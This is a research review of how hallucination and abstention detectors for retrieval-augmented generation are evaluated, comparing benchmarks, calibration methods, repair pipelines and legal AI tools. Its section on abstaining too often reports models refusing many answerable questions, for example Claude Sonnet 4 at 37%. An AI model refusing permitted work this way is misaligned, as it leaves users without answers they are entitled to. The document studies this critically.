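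A hedge is an acknowledgement that the documents lack the answer, followed by related information. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) built a question-answering system for Korean policy reports that hedged on seven to nine of ten unanswerable questions in each run and never refused outright. A detector that must answer yes or no has difficulty classifying hedges. When an LLM judge decided whether each reply was an abstention, it agreed with people in only 45 of 80 cases. Fixed rules that sorted replies into refusals, hedges and answers agreed with people in 67.

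### Abstaining too often

Khoeurn and colleagues also tested a plain RAG system, which refused all ten unanswerable questions. But in each run it also refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones. In about half of these refusals, the search had found at least one passage that the researchers had marked as evidence. They blame these on the system's strict instruction to refuse. In the remaining cases the search had found none of the marked passages, so the model may have been right to abstain given what was retrieved, even though the system as a whole should have answered.

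Itai and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by always supplying the evidence for answerable questions. Their results show how good abstention can hide excessive caution:

| Model and language | Correct on abstention questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Japanese | 95.0% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, English | 96.7% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5, Japanese | 90.0% | 3.7% |
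| GPT-5, English | 93.3% | 9.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best of 15 models at abstaining, but it also withheld the most answers, refusing 20 of the 54 answerable questions (37.0%). With so few questions, the exact rates are uncertain.

The same trade-off appears in larger tests. Muhamed and colleagues found that models with fewer missed refusals tended to have more false ones, with a correlation of −0.78. GPT-4o missed 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Those questions contained mild edits designed to provoke overcaution, so the rate would probably be lower in ordinary use. In the Minecraft test, special training raised a small model's correct abstentions from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the trained model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.

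An overall abstention rate, such as the 5% to 16% in *The Instruction Gap*, therefore can't show whether a model abstains well.

### A high faithfulness score with no documents

Faithfulness scores can be misleading when retrieval returns nothing. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 250 biomedical questions with five search methods and once with no documents. The same model graded the answers using the evaluation tool DeepEval.

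| Condition | Faithfulness | Relevance to the question |
|---|---|---|
| With retrieved passages | 0.893 to 0.902 | 0.658 to 0.701 |
| With no passages | 0.978 | 0.287 |

Bal and Puhan explain that the tool looks for claims that contradict the context. With no context, there is nothing to contradict, so the score is nearly perfect. Every factual claim in those answers is unsupported by the stricter definition of faithfulness.

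Abstentions may also have contributed to the score. The prompt included an instruction to reply "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" if the documents were inadequate, and such a reply would be faithful but score low for relevance. The paper doesn't report how many replies were abstentions, so the score could combine correct abstentions with unsupported answers.

If the shop's search broke and returned no passages, a score of this kind could rise when the chatbot began answering from memory. Checking each claim against the retrieved passages would catch those answers, because there would be no passages to support them.

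## Detector accuracy on shared benchmarks

Many published detector scores come from different answers, labels and fault rates, so nobody can rank the detectors from those scores alone. Running several detectors on the same answers with the same labels gives a fairer comparison. Several studies have done this, and their rankings often differ.

### The same detectors on RAGTruth and TRIVIA+

Chen and colleagues ran the detectors from their label experiments on four datasets. Humans labeled all of them except HaluEval, whose labels were set by the instructions given to ChatGPT. The LLM judge is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. SelfCheckGPT appears twice because the team tried two models to write the comparison answers. The last row shows scores for a detector that flags every answer, calculated from the share of faulty answers in each test set (about 18% for RAGTruth's questions and 35% for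 TRIVIA+).

| Detector | RAGTruth F1 | RAGTruth precision | RAGTruth recall | TRIVIA+ F1 | TRIVIA+ precision | TRIVIA+ recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Mistral 7B | 67.1% | 64.4% | 70.0% | 66.3% | 58.1% | 77.2% |
| Plain judge | 61.7% | 48.2% | 85.6% | 69.4% | 60.1% | 82.1% |
| Few-shot judge | 62.8% | 49.0% | 87.5% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 84.8% |
| Rewritten-prompt judge | 53.8% | 37.3% | 96.3% | 67.0% | 56.4% | 82.6% |
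| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.6% | 21.3% | 91.9% | 67.5% | 62.9% | 72.8% |
| SelfCheckGPT with a small GPT-4 model | 34.2% | 20.9% | 93.8% | 61.4% | 48.6% | 83.5% |
| Flag everything | 30% | 18% | 100% | 52% | 35% | 100% |

The trained Mistral leads on RAGTruth because it raises fewer false alarms. On TRIVIA+, the plain judge leads by three points, but with 645 test answers that gap could be due to chance. An operator with no labelled data would therefore lose little accuracy by starting with a judge.

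The judge did worse on TRIVIA+ than on RAGTruth, despite its higher F1. Its recall was 82%, compared with 86% on RAGTruth, and it wrongly flagged 29% of sound answers, compared with 20% (calculated from the published figures). Its F1 was higher only because TRIVIA+ has about twice the share of faulty answers. The precision figures for RAGTruth are probably too low, since Yu and colleagues found that its annotators had missed many errors.

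SelfCheckGPT's F1 of about 34% on RAGTruth is barely better than flagging everything. The test setup may be part of the reason. SelfCheckGPT normally compares an answer with 20 more from the same model, but here the team used only three, all written by a different model, Claude. If a sound answer by Llama 2 included details that Claude left out, the detector would treat those details as inconsistent.

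All the detectors scored higher on HaluEval, where the errors are ones a model was prompted to make. The trained Mistral had an F1 of 99.6% there, and the others had F1 scores between 82.5% and 87.0%. The detector built by Singh and colleagues also did better on HaluEval, with an AUROC of essentially 1.0, compared with 0.83 on RAGTruth.

The fourth collection, Dolly, contains answers to web-search questions, with 100 source texts. The untrained detectors all had F1 scores between 64.5% and 66.7%, compared with about 62% for flagging everything.

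### Sources over 5,000 characters

Every detector did worse on TRIVIA+ when the source was long. The table gives F1 by the length of the source in characters.

| Detector | Under 1,000 | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 71.2% | 72.2% | 62.1% |
| Few-shot judge | 71.1% | 73.2% | 59.4% |
| Rewritten-prompt judge | 70.1% | 72.5% | 53.5% |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.9% | 73.2% | 50.8% |
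| SelfCheckGPT with a small GPT-4 model | 70.0% | 63.2% | 50.6% |
| Trained Mistral 7B | 72.5% | 70.2% | 50.4% |

The plain judge's score fell the least, by nine points from short to long sources. The three judges are the same model with different prompts. Their scores are within about a point of each other on short sources but almost nine points apart on long ones, so a prompt that works on short passages may need retesting before an operator uses it on manuals or contracts.

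Length may not explain the whole drop. F1 also falls when fewer answers are faulty, and most of the long sources probably come from particular datasets with their own kinds of questions.

Chen and colleagues also ran ReDeEP, which measures the reading model's use of context and memory. Its F1 fell from 63.0% on RAGTruth to 53.5% on TRIVIA+ with Llama 2 7B, and from 61.2% to 53.1% with Llama 2 13B. Both TRIVIA+ scores are close to the 52% for flagging everything. Between 14% and 22% of the TRIVIA+ answers had sources too long for ReDeEP to process. Chen and colleagues treat this as a weakness of detectors that use attention, but Llama 2 can process only 4,096 tokens at a time, so part of the problem may disappear with a newer model.

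### Judges from 2026

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is two years old, and no published test seems to have repeated the TRIVIA+ comparison with a judge model from 2026. The closest evidence comes from other tasks.

Valjakka and colleagues tested seven judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, against 900 human labels. Two human annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.81 on 300 of the same answers, and every automatic method agreed with the main annotator substantially less. The newest judges also differed in how much a prompt about faithfulness made them flag too many answers, so the criterion still needs to be specified even with a more capable model. These judges compared answers with short reference answers, which is an easier reading task than checking them against retrieved passages.

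*Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests a model trained to give calibrated decisions, so when it reports a probability of 80%, it should be right about 80% of the time. Without any training on hallucination data, Jev had an AUROC of 0.788 on RAGTruth prompts when asked a generic question about the answer. A question about faithfulness raised this to 0.880.

The answers behind the second figure came from Llama 3.2 3B, and an LLM judge apparently labeled them. One listed mistake is an answer that adds "which killed 224 people", a death toll missing from the source, which "the judge missed". The targeted question was that judge's own faithfulness prompt, so some of the gain may come from agreeing with the judge, as happened when Chen and colleagues scored one judge against another's labels.

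### Training on answers from the same benchmark

A detector trained on RAGTruth has an advantage when tested on RAGTruth, even on answers it has not seen, because the same six models wrote the training and test answers and the same team of annotators labelled them. *RAGognizer* (2026) shows this advantage by comparing detectors on four question-answering collections. The table gives AUROC for four of the detectors.

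| Detector | RAGTruth | RAGognize | HaluEval | HDM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, larger version | 0.919 | 0.658 | 0.770 | 0.609 |
| HHEM | 0.717 | 0.615 | 0.770 | 0.600 |
| MiniCheck, 7B | 0.631 | 0.835 | 0.814 | 0.717 |
| SelfCheckGPT with NLI | 0.611 | 0.742 | 0.834 | 0.684 |

LettuceDetect, which was trained on RAGTruth's training answers, scores far above the other three detectors on RAGTruth but ranks third on each of the other collections. MiniCheck ranks third on RAGTruth and first on two of the others. The shop's answers will not exactly match any of these collections, so the last three columns are a better guide than the first to how LettuceDetect would perform there. The comparison comes from a paper introducing a rival detector, RAGognizer, which has the highest average score, but that is no obvious reason to doubt the difference between LettuceDetect's results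 on RAGTruth and on the other collections.

### Accuracy against cost

*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) left LettuceDetect out of a comparison for this reason. It tested a low-compute score and five more elaborate methods on identical sentences and sources, and never split answers about the same source between the training and test data.

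The cheap score needs no training. A language model reads the finished answer once with the retrieved context and once without it, and the detector calculates, for each sentence:

gap = average over the sentence's tokens of (log probability with the context − log probability without it)

A small gap means the context made little difference, so the detector treats the sentence as suspicious. Suppose the returns policy raises the probability of "30" from 0.3 to 0.9. That token contributes ln(0.9 / 0.3), or 1.10. If the policy raises the probability of "free" only from 0.7 to 0.8, that token contributes 0.13. The detector can also remove one passage at a time and report which removal lowers a sentence's probability most, so a reviewer knows which passage to check. LUMINA's context score uses a similar comparison, but averages it over the whole answer and replaces the real passages with unrelated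 ones.

The RAGTruth test used 600 answers, half of them hallucinated, with 4,191 sentences in total. The gap had an AUROC between 0.717 and 0.745, depending on which of six models was used. A classifier trained on several versions of the signal reached 0.773, which was better than a standard NLI model and about level with the fact-checking models AlignScore and MiniCheck when those were given one passage at a time. A fact-checker given the full context and a 14-billion-parameter judge were both more accurate, and adding the gap did not improve either.

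The gap's advantage is that it used about one forty-seventh of the judge's computing power, with a reading model of 1.5 billion parameters. Scoring each sentence separately also beat scoring the whole answer on all three benchmarks Bouke used, by 0.033 to 0.071 in AUROC, which supports the earlier suspicion that averaging hides a single bad sentence. The method did worst on short factual questions, which the reading model could often answer without the context. It is therefore better suited to summaries than to a chatbot answering one-line questions about returns.

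### Answer length as a detector

Bouke also compared the signal with a baseline that used answer length and perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. *The Illusion of Progress* explains why such a baseline matters. It compares established detectors with scores that use only length, on two models' answers to questions from three public datasets. The table gives the average AUROC over the three datasets.

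| Score | Answers by Llama 3.1 8B | Answers by Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of repeated answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length between repeated answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Semantic entropy groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. EigenScore compares the hidden states of repeated answers. On Mistral's answers, average answer length beat every method in the table except semantic entropy, and the length of a single answer did about as well as EigenScore. EigenScore may largely measure length, because its correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

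Length is still an unreliable detector. Semantic entropy beat all three length scores for both models, and the best length score for Llama was the worst for Mistral. The models also answered without retrieved context, and GPT-4o mini labeled their answers for truth, counting refusals as hallucinations. In the returns example, length would rank the answers in the wrong order. The sound answer is longer than the free-shipping answer because it uses a whole sentence to say that the policy doesn't cover return shipping.

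The researchers also found that the labels could favour detectors that respond to length. Many earlier studies labelled an answer as hallucinated when its ROUGE overlap with a reference was below 0.3, and answers of more than 100 tokens always scored below that threshold, whether or not they were right. On Mistral's answers to Google search questions, perplexity looked like a good detector with ROUGE labels (AUROC 0.852) but was a weak one with the judge's labels (0.584). The drop is 31% of the original score; the researchers report 45.9% because they divided by the lower score.

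### HalluScan's two rankings

Ahmed Cherif's *HalluScan* compares six detection methods, but its first and revised results rank them differently. In the first results, NLI has the highest AUROC, at 0.88, and a method that retrieves outside evidence for each claim is second, at 0.66. In the revised results, NLI is third and the evidence-retrieval method is last.

| Method | Revised AUROC |
|---|---|
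| Self-evaluation | 0.688 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.638 |
| NLI | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.527 |
| LLM judge | 0.510 |
| Retrieval of outside evidence | 0.454 |

The first ranking used only 24 questions, eight from each of three subjects. The revision deserves more weight because it uses 150 questions and 600 answers, although its abstract still reports 0.88.

Even the revised ranking differs from the results on RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, where judges did well. The answering models had only 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and Cherif ran everything on one small GPU, so the judge was presumably of similar size. Results from such a small judge would be weak evidence of how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet performs. The labels also came from comparing answers with reference answers, which tests whether the answers are true. Two of the three question sets, TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, normally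 come without a source passage, so NLI had little to compare the answers with.

The mix of questions also distorts the averages. By these labels, 93% of the TruthfulQA answers were hallucinated, compared with only 2.5% (5 of 200) of the ARC-Challenge answers. When the scores are pooled, a method can do well merely by giving higher scores to TruthfulQA answers. The highest AUROC on a single subject, 0.93, depends on those five ARC-Challenge errors.

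Three of the methods tended to rate correct answers as riskier than wrong ones, and Cherif reversed their scores before ranking them. The reversal seems to have lowered the AUROC of the method that retrieves outside evidence. Reversing a score changes its AUROC from x to 1 − x, so this method's 0.454 would have been 0.546 without the reversal, placing it fourth. An operator would need labelled answers to discover that a score should be reversed.

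*HalluScan* defines "instruction hallucination" as breaking a prompt's rules, such as those on format or length, but doesn't measure how well detectors catch it. Its labels are based on whether an answer matches the reference, which doesn't show whether the answer was in the right format, so none of the six scores in the table measures detection of this kind of failure.

### A comparison linked to a vendor

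*Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) compared five detectors on six collections of RAG answers. The detectors were an LLM judge, HHEM, two language models trained to grade answers (Prometheus 2 and Lynx), and the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM). TLM combines a model's assessment of an answer with the consistency of repeated answers and the probabilities of their words. Cleanlab sells TLM, and the study's code is in a Cleanlab repository.

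TLM was among the top two detectors on all six collections. The other top-two detector was the judge on two sets of questions about company finances and on DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic. The remaining detectors were of little use on DROP. Prometheus was in the top two with TLM on simplified explanations and on one set of medical questions. On questions about Covid-19, TLM led, with Prometheus and the judge behind it.

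Cleanlab has a stake in the results, which is a reason to want an independent repeat, and some of the choices in the comparison favoured TLM. It counts any incorrect answer as a hallucination, which suits TLM, a method that estimates whether an answer can be trusted, better than HHEM and Lynx, which check answers against a source.

The judge was also basic. It used GPT-4o mini, as TLM did, but scored each answer from 1 to 5. With so few possible scores, many sound answers tie with faulty ones, and AUROC gives only half credit for a tie. TLM also draws on repeated answers, so some of its lead may come from using more computation per answer.

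Sardana left out Lynx's results on four of the six collections because Lynx was trained on them. This was fair, but it means Lynx was compared on only two. Sardana also dropped parts of the original benchmark after finding many labelling errors. That is reasonable, though it would be better if someone without a product in the test made that decision.

### A signal that changes direction

Like three of the methods in *HalluScan*, a detector based on text similarity can point in opposite directions for different answering models. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested one on 5,767 answers from RAGTruth's question-answering part. The method works as follows:

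1. Compute an embedding for the question, each retrieved passage and each answer sentence of more than ten tokens.
2. Link passages to the question, to answer sentences and to each other wherever the similarity is at least 0.4.
3. Give the answer a high score if its sentences have many links to passages, and a low score if they have none.

Sound answers should score higher than hallucinated ones. With the 0.4 threshold, they did for all three Llama 2 models, but the order was reversed for Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Shen attributes this to Llama 2 drifting from the wording of the passages when it hallucinates, while the GPT models stay close to it. For example, GPT-4 added an unsupported step to instructions for cleaning under a laptop keyboard, but the answer resembled the passages so closely that it got the highest possible score. The 60-day answer would also be hard to catch, because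 its wording is almost identical to the policy's.

The explanation is plausible, but the reversal depends on the threshold. The table gives the average score of sound answers minus that of hallucinated ones, so a negative number means the signal wrongly scored hallucinated answers higher on average.

| Answering model | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +0.016 | +0.031 | +0.037 |
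| Llama 2 13B | +0.029 | +0.074 | +0.092 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.007 | +0.027 | +0.041 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.010 | +0.025 | +0.094 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.008 | +0.048 | +0.102 |
| GPT-4 | −0.038 | −0.023 | +0.019 |

At 0.6, the signal has the expected direction for all six models and is strongest for GPT-3.5. Shen argues that 0.4 is the most informative setting because it separates the model families most clearly, and that sound and hallucinated answers become harder to distinguish at higher settings. The table shows the opposite, with wider gaps for all three Llama models. The GPT-4 result also comes from very few hallucinated answers, about six of 146 if the test set has the same 4.4% rate as the whole collection.

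The overall AUROC was 0.556. Shen raised it to 0.669 by reversing the scores for Mistral and the GPT models, and takes this as evidence that the signal is useful once its direction is known. But neither group scored above 0.524 on its own. Most of the improvement must come from separating the two groups, which helps because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hallucinate much less often than Llama 2. The safest lesson is that operators should check a similarity score on labelled answers from the model they use, at the threshold they use.

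### Setting a threshold with a limit on misses

Conformal calibration is a way to choose the threshold so that the detector misses no more than a chosen share of hallucinations on average. It works with any detector that produces a risk score. With a limit of 5% and 99 answers known to contain hallucinations, the steps are:

1. Score the 99 answers and sort them from lowest to highest.
2. Multiply the limit by one more than the number of answers: 0.05 × (99 + 1) = 5.
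3. Flag every new answer that scores at or above the fifth-lowest of the 99.

If a new hallucination comes from the same source as the 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all of them are ranked together. The detector misses it only if it ranks among the lowest five, so the chance of a miss is 5%.

If the second step doesn't give a whole number, rounding down is safer. The formula in *The Semantic Illusion* rounds up, which lets the expected miss rate go slightly above the limit. With a 5% limit and fewer than 19 known hallucinations, the second step gives a number below 1, and the only way to guarantee the limit is to flag everything.

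The 5% is also an average over many possible sets of 99 answers. For any one set, the true miss rate would typically be between 3% and 7%.

The procedure limits misses but not false alarms, which depend on how well the score separates sound answers from faulty ones. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Debu Sinha set a 5% limit on misses for a score that averaged three signals: the similarity of the answer's embedding to the sources, an NLI verdict on the answer's least-supported sentence, and the share of the answer's words with no close match in the sources.

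| Test set | Hallucinations caught | Sound answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| GPT-3's Wikipedia-style passages | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | 94.5% | 100% |

The method caught about 95% of hallucinations every time, as intended. On RAGTruth this meant wrongly flagging 87.7% of the sound answers. If 40 of 1,000 answers contained hallucinations, a detector with these rates would catch 38 of them and raise 842 false alarms, so about one flag in 23 would be correct. The 50% figure is much less certain because 92% of GPT-3's passages contained hallucinations, leaving at most about 20 sound ones to measure it on.

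Sinha concludes that real hallucinations are so close in meaning to sound answers that similarity scores cannot tell them apart. HaluEval is weak evidence for this, because its errors were generated by prompting and the trained Mistral model distinguished them from sound answers almost perfectly. RAGTruth's naturally occurring errors are better evidence, but only about similarity scores.

On a sample from HaluEval, a GPT-4o mini judge caught 67% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 7% of sound answers. Sinha estimates that the similarity score would wrongly flag 78% of sound answers at the same detection rate, so the judge was clearly better. But the judge gave yes-or-no verdicts, so an operator could not lower a threshold to catch more hallucinations. To guarantee that no more than 5% are missed, the operator would need a judge that gives graded scores and would have to accept more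 false alarms.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the known hallucinations and the new ones are similar enough that their order doesn't matter. Changing the answering model, the document collection or the typical question can violate this assumption. So can calibrating on prompted hallucinations, since natural ones may score lower.

Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, used conformal methods to choose which retrieved passages to keep. This improved answer quality by up to 6% on some datasets, but they warn that the statistical guarantee doesn't hold in general, because exchangeability depends on how the retriever works.

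*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) addresses changes in the mix of cases after calibration. Its version for hallucination detection also calibrates only on hallucinated answers and aims for a chosen recall. This method might help a shop whose customers ask mainly about deliveries in December and returns in January. Adapting a threshold to a new answering model that makes errors unlike any in the calibration set would be much harder.

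### No benchmark covers both failures

No published benchmark appears to compare fixed rules with learned detectors on both hallucinations and instruction violations. Each existing collection lacks something needed for this comparison.

| Collection | Hallucinations | Instruction violations | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ | Human labels | No labels | A way to score detectors of instruction violations |
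| FollowRAG | No labels | Verdicts from code | Faithfulness labels, and instructions that need judgement |
| The Instruction Gap | Verdicts from an LLM judge | Counts from an LLM judge | Human labels to score the judge against |
| FACTS Grounding's trial sets | Human labels | Human labels for whether the response addresses the request | Labels for the operator's instructions, and any test of fixed rules |

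FollowRAG's checking programs define what counts as a violation, so a fixed rule that copies one of them would automatically score 100%. FollowRAG could still test an LLM judge by measuring how often the judge agrees with the programs.

Even without a joint benchmark, researchers can rank hallucination detectors by their recall and false-alarm rates on the same RAGTruth or TRIVIA+ answers. They can also run a rule and a judge on the same outputs to test whether those outputs follow a single instruction that code can check, as Fu and colleagues did with their healthcare narratives. A rule's accuracy at finding missing citations is not comparable to a judge's F1 on unsupported claims, because the two numbers measure different failures in different answers.

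A joint test of hallucination and instruction-following detection would need people to label each answer twice, once against the retrieved context and once against every instruction in the prompt. An answer that is supported by the context but omits required citations would then pass the first check and fail the second. Each detector would also need to receive the operator's full prompt. Of the five detectors in Sardana's comparison, TLM comes closest to meeting this requirement because it receives the same prompt as the answering model, but the comparison's labels record only whether each answer was correct.

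## Repairing flagged answers and monitoring systems in use

After flagging a faulty answer, the system still has to withhold it, pass it to a person or repair it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compares three kinds of automatic repair on RAGTruth answers.

### From flagged answers to flagged claims

The researchers trained Llama 2 13B on RAGTruth's human labels and ran it on the collection's 2,700 test answers. It flagged 916, of which 740 contained a hallucination according to the labels, a precision of 80.8%. It missed another 203 hallucinated answers, which never reached the repair stage, so its recall was 78.5%.

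This detector came from the best of five training runs with different random seeds. One run failed, with an F1 of 41.4%, while the other four scored between 77.5% and 79.6%. Choosing the best run raised the reported F1 by only about a point over the average successful run. One of five runs with the smaller Llama 2 7B also failed. The detector from that run returned nothing for any of the 20 answers the team inspected, although its training loss had looked normal. An operator who trains a detector once and never inspects its output could easily deploy a broken one.

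Code then split the 916 answers into 7,926 atomic claims. Qwen2.5 32B, the verifier, read each claim with the source and judged whether the source supported it:

support = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.2 and "No" a probability of 0.6, the support score is 0.25. The 3,014 claims that scored below 0.5 went to repair.

The team could match 6,921 of the claims to the original text and compare the verdicts with the annotators' marks. The verifier ranked claims well, with an AUROC of 0.881, but only 40.1% of its flags were right, partly because supported claims outnumbered unsupported ones by almost five to one. It flagged 1,035 of the 1,206 unsupported claims (85.8%) and 1,549 of the 5,715 supported ones (27.1%). Flagging only claims with a score below 0.1 would have raised precision to just 46.4%. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real errors, since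 Yu and colleagues found many errors that RAGTruth's annotators had missed.

### Deletion, replacement and rewriting

In one example, the source supports a possible 15-year sentence but not the date of an arrest.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original claim | She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. |
| Deletion | (nothing) |
| Replacement with source text | She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison. |
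| Rewriting | She could face 15 years in prison. |

Gupta's credit card system returned errors to the model that had written the explanation, whereas this pipeline uses a separate model, Qwen2.5 7B, to rewrite the text. Before accepting a rewrite, the system checks it for numbers, dates and names missing from the source, then runs the verifier again. If the rewrite fails, the system tries text from the source instead, and if that fails too, it deletes the claim.

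The rewriting and replacement methods differ less than their names suggest, because both often used their fallbacks. The rewriting method deleted 1,642 of the 3,014 claims, rewrote 913 and replaced 459 with source text. The replacement method deleted 2,248 and replaced 766.

Three LLM judges then checked the repaired answers for hallucinations. The table shows the share of the 916 answers that each judge labeled as hallucinated. The 75% for replacement is calculated from the published figures for clean and hallucinated answers.

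| Version | Text kept | Qwen2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Deletion | 64% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replacement | 75% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewriting | 80% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

Deletion scored best on hallucination but kept the least text. Some of that advantage is inevitable, because a shorter answer has fewer claims for a judge to flag, and an empty one would get a perfect score. Kept text isn't always useful. In one restaurant description, the system replaced a claim about the ambiance with a source sentence calling the menu "too scattered and overwhelming", which counted as kept text. The researchers did not measure whether the repaired answers were complete or helpful, so they don't recommend any of the three methods.

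Deleting the false claim would also leave a fault in the shop's free-shipping answer. The remaining answer would be "You have 30 days to return an order (Returns policy)." This is faithful, but it still violates the prompt's instructions because it omits the required statement that the policy does not cover return shipping. A good rewrite could add that statement, but nothing in the pipeline checks for it.

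### Edits to answers labelled clean

The detector wrongly flagged 176 answers that RAGTruth labels as clean, and the pipeline edited 83.5% of them. The other 1,581 clean answers passed through unchanged, so the whole system edited about 8% of clean answers.

The verifier's false alarms explain most of these edits. Flagged answers contained almost nine claims on average, and a single flagged claim triggers an edit. If the verifier wrongly flags 27% of supported claims and its errors are independent, a clean answer with nine claims has a 94% chance of being changed. When deletion changed a clean answer, it removed 2.7 claims on average.

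It is unclear how many of these edits did harm. Before any repair, the three judges labeled 74%, 78% and 98% of the 176 clean answers as hallucinated. Some of those answers probably contain errors that the annotators missed, but the judges are too strict to show how many.

The three judges also disagreed about how much repair helped. They ranked the methods in the same order, but deletion lowered the share of hallucinated answers by 39 percentage points according to Qwen, 26 according to Llama and 4 according to Gemma. Agreement between pairs of judges (kappa) ranged from 0.07 to 0.48. On the original answers, Gemma's agreement with the human labels was 0.03, close to chance.

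Even a single model, Qwen2.5 32B, gave inconsistent verdicts when it served as both the verifier and one of the judges. As the verifier, it had passed every claim that remained after deletion, but as a judge of whole answers, it still found hallucinations in 54.4% of the resulting answers. An operator who uses one model both to repair answers and to grade the repairs should therefore not expect the two verdicts to match.

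### Commercial legal research tools

Outsiders can rarely inspect the checks inside a commercial product, but they can test its answers. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 legal questions to three research tools between March and May 2024. They registered the questions in advance so that the results would not influence their choice, and graded the answers by hand. Another grader rechecked 48 of the responses and agreed with 85% of the original labels.

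The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate and about 17% hallucinated. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33%. It also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but 62% of its responses were incomplete, meaning that it refused, did not address the question or gave no citation. Almost half of its complete answers were hallucinated.

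These rates are not directly comparable with those from RAGTruth, because Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it is false or cites a source that does not support it under current law. An answer that accurately reports an overruled case is therefore a hallucination in their study, even though it is faithful to the retrieved context. They count a correct answer without citations as incomplete, not hallucinated.

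The researchers compared the answers with the listed sources to identify likely causes. The percentages are shares of each tool's hallucinated answers, and an answer can have several causes.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
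| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A detector that compares answers with retrieved passages should help most with reasoning errors. For example, Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognized players' rights to content they created in the game *Second Life*, but the passage only described an announcement by the defendant. The detector would help less with Lexis+ AI, whose errors more often came from retrieving the wrong source or one that no longer applied.

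Magesh and colleagues also suspect that one of Westlaw's safeguards made errors harder to find. The tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They think it wrote the text first and then suppressed citations to cases marked as bad law. If so, the false claim stayed in the answer without the citation that could have alerted readers to the error.

The study did not test any detector. LexisNexis had described at least five "checkpoints" for each prompt, but outsiders do not know what these were or how many errors they stopped. The questions were deliberately hard, so the rates are not estimates of how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in ordinary use. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) adds that the tested products appear to be older versions, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

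### What Air Canada's link did not excuse

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the bereavement-fare case, the chatbot's reply linked to the policy page that contradicted it. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information there, but the Civil Resolution Tribunal held that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. It also rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02.

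A rule that checks only whether an answer links to a real source would have passed this reply. Comparing the reply with the linked page should have revealed the contradiction, if the detector had that page. Without monitoring, an operator can take months to learn of an error. Moffatt received the reply in November 2022 and sent the airline a screenshot the following February. A representative then admitted that the wording was misleading and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The decision records no earlier acknowledgement of the error.

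The decision is evidence of who may have to pay for an undetected error, but not of how often such errors occur or which detector would have caught this one.

### How many failures do common metrics detect?

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, draws on more than 150 papers to sort RAG failures into 12 types. It reports that three evaluation tools, RAGAS, ARES and RGB, together detect only 17.1% of failures. The table shows five of the types.

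| Failure | Share of all failures | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| The documents do not contain the answer | 12.7% | 8.3% |
| The answer is unfaithful to the context | 10.8% | 71.4% |
| The model answers from memory and ignores the context | 8.1% | 5.9% |
| Instructions lose influence as the context grows | 5.2% | 0% |
| The content is correct but the format is wrong | 4.4% | 0% |

The fourth type, which Guo calls "instruction dilution", matches Dong and colleagues' observation that compliance fell when they added passages to a prompt. The last two types make up almost a tenth of failures, and none of the tools detects them. Guo combined an analysis of each tool's scope with actual tests, so the tools' zero scores may only reflect that no tool claims to cover these failures.

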